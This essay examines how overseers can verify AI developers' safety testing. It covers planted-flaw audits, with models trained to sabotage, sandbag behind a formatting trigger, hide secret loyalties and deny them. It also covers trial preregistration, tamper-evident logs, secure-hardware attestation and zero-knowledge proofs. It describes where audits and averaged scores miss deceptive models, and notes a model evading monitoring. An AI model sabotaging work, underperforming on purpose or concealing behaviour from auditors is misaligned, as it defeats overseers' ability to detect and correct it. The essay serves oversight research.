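Anthropic had better results when it tested its own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits had two hours to review the results. He correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or harmless.

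The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence of the other two in individual transcripts, but left it out when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If a safety case had reported only the averages, it would not have revealed two of the saboteurs, even though the developer already had the evidence.

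Nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing, and the researcher knew some of them might be saboteurs. Someone auditing a real model shortly before its release may be less suspicious.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. They taught each model its behaviour through either documents describing it or examples of it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and could make ten guesses. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

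If the agent had also found 6 genuine flaws, an overseer would estimate that it had missed about 6 more using the first rate, or about 21 more using the second. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably find more, but it would still be unclear which group most resembles a model with a real problem.

### METR's objection

METR raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. The report cited the human and automated searches for the hidden objective as evidence that Anthropic's audits work. METR was not surprised that the auditors had succeeded, especially with access to the training data, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought their success was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour. METR called the objection minor, meaning that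 it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

The objection matters more when a safety case relies heavily on an audit. An audit of 2,100 typical conversations would almost certainly include a behaviour that appears in 1% of such conversations. If the behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, the audit has a 19% chance of including it. Auditors improve these odds by choosing situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, but they have to think of the right situation.

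Later experiments mostly support METR. The investigators of the sandbagging models missed Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Anthropic's saboteurs were openly destructive. Anthropic's real audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. *AuditBench* is a partial exception. One of its models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else. With the right tool, the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions of the model.

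An overseer could plant flaws of varying difficulty and report a separate detection rate for each level. Investigators who miss the easy flaws have clearly not done enough, but they may still miss a subtle danger even if they find all the easy ones.

### Repeating the developer's tests

An outsider can check for weak elicitation without planting anything by trying to get a better result from the same model. If the developer reports a score of 30% and an outsider gets 45% on the same tasks, the developer did not bring out the model's full ability. With 100 tasks, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance, but with 20 it easily could. A lower score from the outsider is only weak evidence that the developer tried hard enough, since outside testers often have less time and worse tools.

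The outsider needs to choose its own prompts and software. If it used the developer's settings, it could check whether the developer reported the score accurately, but it would repeat any weakness in the developer's elicitation.

Oak's hacking ability came back when the descriptions of its tools were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The team that trained Oak had set this trigger on purpose, but an ordinary model may also do better with a format that its developer knows and an outsider doesn't. In its checklist for Opus 4, METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of no abilities that depended on tools, formatting or settings it had not shared.

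Outside testers have found things that developers' reports missed. For example, METR found early evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring, and SecureBio found that o3 was better at virology than o1. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their strongest internal alignment tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results helped it learn about its own models' limitations.

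None of these is a clean comparison in which an outsider used the same test and simply tried harder. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is still promising, because a rival has the skill and computing power to test a model properly and a commercial reason to find faults. But two companies that test each other regularly might learn to go easy on each other.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on a few correct answers to a test before relying on its score, and an outsider could do the same as a check. In their experiment, this training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, which confused the people looking for sandbagging. That problem matters less to an overseer who is checking elicitation. A single example can't teach a model much, so if training on one makes the score jump, the original score was probably too low, whether or not the model was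 hiding anything.

### Who should plant the flaws

The developer has the model and the staff to plant flaws in it, but it would benefit from choosing easy ones. The *AuditBench* results show that a developer could more than double its apparent detection rate just by changing how it plants the flaws. An overseer or an independent body should therefore choose them. Few outsiders can train a developer's best model, so a separate team inside the company might have to do the training and keep the details from the investigators. In Anthropic's test, the researcher who looked for the saboteurs also co-wrote the study. That is reasonable for research, but an overseer would need someone more independent.

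The planted flaws also have to match what the investigators are supposed to find. During its 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on METR's own collection of AI misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely resemble what the company was monitoring for. The reason was sensible, but an overseer might not want the company being tested to influence that decision.

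### Can investigators recognise a planted flaw?

Training a model to have a flaw can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make their models easier to audit than real ones. The agent discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in the training examples presumably had. If the favouritism had developed gradually during ordinary training, there might have been no such examples to reveal.

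Decoys reduce this problem. Some of the harmless models in the sandbagging experiment had also received extra training, so the investigators couldn't win just by noticing that somebody had altered a model. Decoys also penalise investigators who call everything suspicious.

### Would a developer work hard only on the test?

A developer that knows which model contains the planted flaw can search that model carefully and neglect the one it wants to release. The test then measures the investigators' ability rather than how well they examined the release model. Fining the developer for missing the planted flaw would not help, because it could avoid the fine without examining the release model.

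The incentive changes if the investigators can't tell the real model from a copy with a planted danger. Suppose the overseer in the two-round example gives the developer both models, unlabelled, and fines it for missing the planted danger. The developer now has to pay for two rounds on each model, at a total cost of 20. If it reports whatever it finds, a fine above about 62 makes running all four rounds more profitable than running fewer. This minimum fine is lower than the value of approval.

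Employees who have worked on a model for months would probably recognise it even without a label. The developer might also have to investigate several altered copies before the overseer had a useful estimate of the detection rate, and somebody would have to make sure that no copy with a planted danger was released.

Planting flaws in a developer's records would be easier, because it requires no training. When Anthropic first searched its 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts for incidents, its AI agent missed a set of the transcripts. Suppose that set contained a tenth of the transcripts, and someone had secretly added 20 realistic fake incidents at random across the full collection. There would have been an 88% chance that at least one was in the missed set, and the company could have noticed the gap before publishing its findings. Investigators would search the real and planted records together,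 so they couldn't save their effort for the test.

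## Registering tests in advance, keeping secure logs and proving that tests were run

Planted flaws can measure how good investigators are, but an overseer may also need to know which tests a developer ran and whether it reported all of them. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and its main response was to make researchers register each trial publicly before they knew the results.

### How registration changed drug trials

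A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. It has more freedom over what it sends to medical journals, and researchers can compare the two sets of results.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's conclusions with the published articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, and most of the remaining 14 appeared in articles that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that the drugs' effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set.

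Companies can also hide a bad result inside a larger publication. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of 74 antidepressant trials had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles combining several trials. Only 12% of such articles examined whether the drug worked better than a placebo. Averaging the results of many AI tests can similarly hide a bad one, as the averages in Anthropic's experiment hid two of its three saboteurs.

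Journals and regulators began to require registration in about 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Half of the 30 trials were positive, about the same share as for the older drugs, but journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11%. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

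Five of the eight negative trials that journals still did not report accurately were unpublished trials of the drug vilazodone. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of the five. This fits the idea that registration helps, although the trials may be older than the registration rules.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Researchers registered all 25 later trials and had to name the main outcome beforehand, and two of these trials (8%) found a benefit.

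Registration may not explain the whole drop. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that the institute became more involved in running the trials. The choice of main outcome may also have contributed. In their list, about half of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a treatment can often change more easily than the number of deaths or heart attacks.

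The later group itself provides better evidence. In 12 of those 25 trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the one they had registered. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, these 12 trials (48%) could have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57%.

Registration would probably do less for AI safety than for drug trials. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, and a careless trial often finds none, so the company has a reason to run the trial well. An AI developer wants its tests to find no danger, so careless tests help it. Registering the tests would make it harder to hide bad results, but a developer could still register weak tests and report all the results honestly.

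### How a developer could register its tests

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network. It could make its testing checkable in seven steps:

1. The developer writes a test plan. The plan names the model version, the tasks, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the red team's time, and the score that would count as dangerous.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from any file. Changing one comma in the plan gives a completely different hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing what a short plan contains and checking their guess against the hash.
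3. It sends the hash to the overseer, who records the date. The plan itself can stay secret for now.
4. The testing software logs every run, including runs that crash or that somebody stops. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits or deletes an old entry breaks the chain.
5. The software sends the latest hash to the overseer every day. Otherwise the developer could rewrite the whole log and recompute all the hashes.
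6. If the developer changes the plan, it files a dated amendment and gives the reason.
7. In the safety case, the developer accounts for every planned test. A reviewer gets the plan and the log, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those the overseer kept.

The account of the planned tests might look like this:

| Planned test | Log | Account in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 40 practice networks, 10 attempts each | 400 runs | Complete. The model broke into none of them. |
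| The same networks after further training | 400 runs, then 400 more with new settings | Both sets of results, and the reason for the second set. |
| Six weeks of red-teaming | Activity on 11 days | The team stopped early to meet the release date. |
| Attacks lasting several days, with notes kept between sessions | No runs | Dropped. The claim now covers only attacks that take less than a day. |

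In an ordinary safety case, the developer could report just the first row.

The overseer would learn more by reading the plan in confidence before the tests begin. A reviewer could then ask for a missing test before anyone knows its result, when the developer has less reason to resist. This would also discourage developers from registering a very short plan that is easy to complete.

A developer cannot plan every test in advance, because a good red team follows up surprises. The overseer should take a danger found by an unplanned test as seriously as any other, but give less weight to an unplanned test that finds nothing, since the developer may have chosen to report it after seeing the result.

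Logs could cover training too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research for outsiders to review how a developer responded to warning signs during a training run. The developer would record each change it made to the training, what it had seen and why it acted. Each change may look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would need the full record to notice that the developer had repeatedly trained the model to stop writing worrying reasoning.

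### Early examples and reporting standards

No leading AI developer seems to follow the whole procedure, but reporting standards have begun to cover parts of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out the standard that Reed and colleagues used to compare three system cards. For full credit, a developer has to disclose whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the results, so one that registered nothing could meet this requirement by saying so.

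*Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further and asks that, before building an evaluation, its makers write a plan that outsiders can verify. The plan should state what the evaluation is meant to show and how they will choose or exclude tasks. This covers the test's design, but a developer could still run the test many times and report only one result. To address this problem in academic research, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

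Researchers have already used similar methods in small studies. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in git, a system that records changes to files, before any data were collected. Its software also checked the model's name after every call and stopped if the name was wrong. However, the owner of a git record can replace the whole history without being detected unless somebody else holds a copy or a hash of it, and the name check depends on the company that runs the model reporting the name correctly.

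*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests preventing secret trial runs by registering a study before the models it will use are released. The researchers first ran their study on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final method and rules for which future models would count, then applied the method to six models that came out later. They could not have tried it on those six beforehand, because nobody outside the companies that made them had access.

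A developer does have its own model before release, and earlier versions from partway through training. To get the same protection, an overseer would have to ask for the test plan before training starts. The plan would then need more amendments, since nobody knows at that point exactly what the model will be able to do.

### Using secure hardware to prove that a test ran

A log is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and the developer controls that software. Secure hardware, such as an enclave, can provide stronger evidence. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of the software inside it with a key that nobody can extract. This signature is a form of attestation, and outsiders can check it to confirm which software is running.

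In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to test AI models with such hardware. The developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the developer later serves customers from another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash and runs only the tested model.

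Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Most of the difference arose because the enclave had no GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and they expected that enclaves with suitable GPUs could cut the total to about five times the normal cost.

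The model also had to be compressed to fit, and it answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. A similar drop on a test for dangerous abilities would make the uncompressed model look safer than it is. The attestation would still be valid, because it covers the compressed model.

By August 2026, a commercial model had gone through a similar process. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first evaluator was AVERI, an institute run by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*,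 and the second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In a 2024 trial of the same software, PySyft, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the much older model GPT-2.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how the two sides can cooperate without trusting each other. Each uploads its material and approves the other's code before anything runs. Either side may redact code that contains trade secrets, as long as the redacted parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power. A developer that rented the machine could therefore stop a test that was going badly, so an overseer would want a record of which tests started and which finished.

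MINT Research explains that the pilot fell short of this design in two ways. AVERI agreed to go ahead although some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor restricted to approved functions. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. AVERI gave Google its results privately, and nobody published a safety score.

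Computing power was no longer the main expense. The report puts the extra computing cost at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of its chips, and says legal agreements and code review were the larger burden. Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but larger models need several. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says newer chips can protect a model spread across up to eight GPUs while running at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but a company with a leading model could pay for the extra computing even if the slowdown were much larger.

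### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to AI tests in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights and the model's answers to a set of questions. Each answer comes with a proof that a model with that hash produced it. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

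These proofs are quick to check but very slow to make. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took about 46 minutes to make and less than three seconds to check. Each token a model writes needs its own proof, so a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving a single token from an 8-billion-parameter model would take nearly three years.

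South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for the most capable models. Faster methods exist, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still judged this approach to be orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. The two approaches also require trust in different things:

| Method | Model | Cost | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware, Schnabl and colleagues | Compressed Llama-3.1-8B | About 48 times normal computing | Amazon, which supplied the hardware |
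| Secure hardware, Google pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Under 5% extra computing, plus legal work and code review | The chip makers and Google |
| Zero-knowledge proof, South and colleagues | Language model with 250,000 parameters | About 46 minutes per token | The cryptography and its initial set-up |

Researchers have found several ways to attack secure hardware. An overseer could run the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a false result would require more than one chip to fail. But this makes leaks more likely, because one broken chip could expose the model or the test questions.

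For now, secure hardware is the practical choice for large models. Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for small systems, or for occasional checks where the overseer does not want to trust any manufacturer.

### What these methods cannot prove

South and colleagues note that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could prove that its model failed a test that even a dangerous model would fail. Reviewers who can read the test code can see which prompts and tools the developer used, and so judge part of the elicitation. They can judge less of it if some of the code is blacked out. A red team's work is even harder to prove, because a log can record every message the team sent but not how much thought went into the messages.

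A developer can also rehearse a test secretly on its own computers, outside the log and the enclave, and register it only if the model does badly. As with privately repeated rounds, a developer with several tests to choose from will probably find one that misses the danger. The log would still be complete and the attestation genuine, so reviewers could not detect the rehearsals from either.

Companies certainly test in private. Meta tried 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, as MINT Research notes.

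If the questions are hidden, as in the Google pilot, a developer cannot rehearse the exact test but can still practise on similar ones. An overseer could also compare the log with the developer's computing bills or ask employees whether anyone ran the test earlier.

The tested model may also differ from the one in use. Customers could check this if the developer ran the model in enclaves, or if it had to prove on request which model had produced an answer. If a developer secretly used a different model for 5% of requests, customers who challenged 60 answers at random would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But a matching hash only shows that the weights are the same. The developer could give the model new tools, memory or instructions that make it more dangerous without changing the weights. And when a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to challenge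 its answers.

### Why counting hours or computing power can backfire

Logs and secure hardware make spending easier to verify, but requiring a minimum number of hours or amount of computing power does not by itself give a developer a reason to run real tests. In the two-round example, suppose the overseer approves any clean report that comes with proof that the developer spent 10 on testing. A developer that runs two real rounds can expect 73.2, as before, while one that spends the 10 on tests that could never find anything gets 90. The rule stops the developer from saving money on tests, but a real finding would still block approval, so the developer does better by not finding anything.

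Raising the spending requirement makes this worse. If the developer has to spend 50, it can run ten real rounds, which would catch almost every dangerous model, and expect to get about 30. If it wastes the money instead, it gets 50. The advantage of wasting the money grows from 16.8 to 20 because a better search is more likely to find a danger.

A developer could easily use up the budget by running the same test thousands of times or having AI agents produce millions of similar transcripts. Investigators who found a more efficient method would look worse. In the sandbagging experiment, an overseer who counted hours would have given more credit for the 160 hours of work that led investigators to the wrong conclusion than for the training on a single correct answer that corrected it.

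Rewards for finding planted dangers avoid this problem, because a developer earns nothing just for using time and computing power. Records of both are still useful as warning signs. If a developer planned six weeks of red-teaming but its log shows activity on only 11 days, a reviewer has good reason to ask why.
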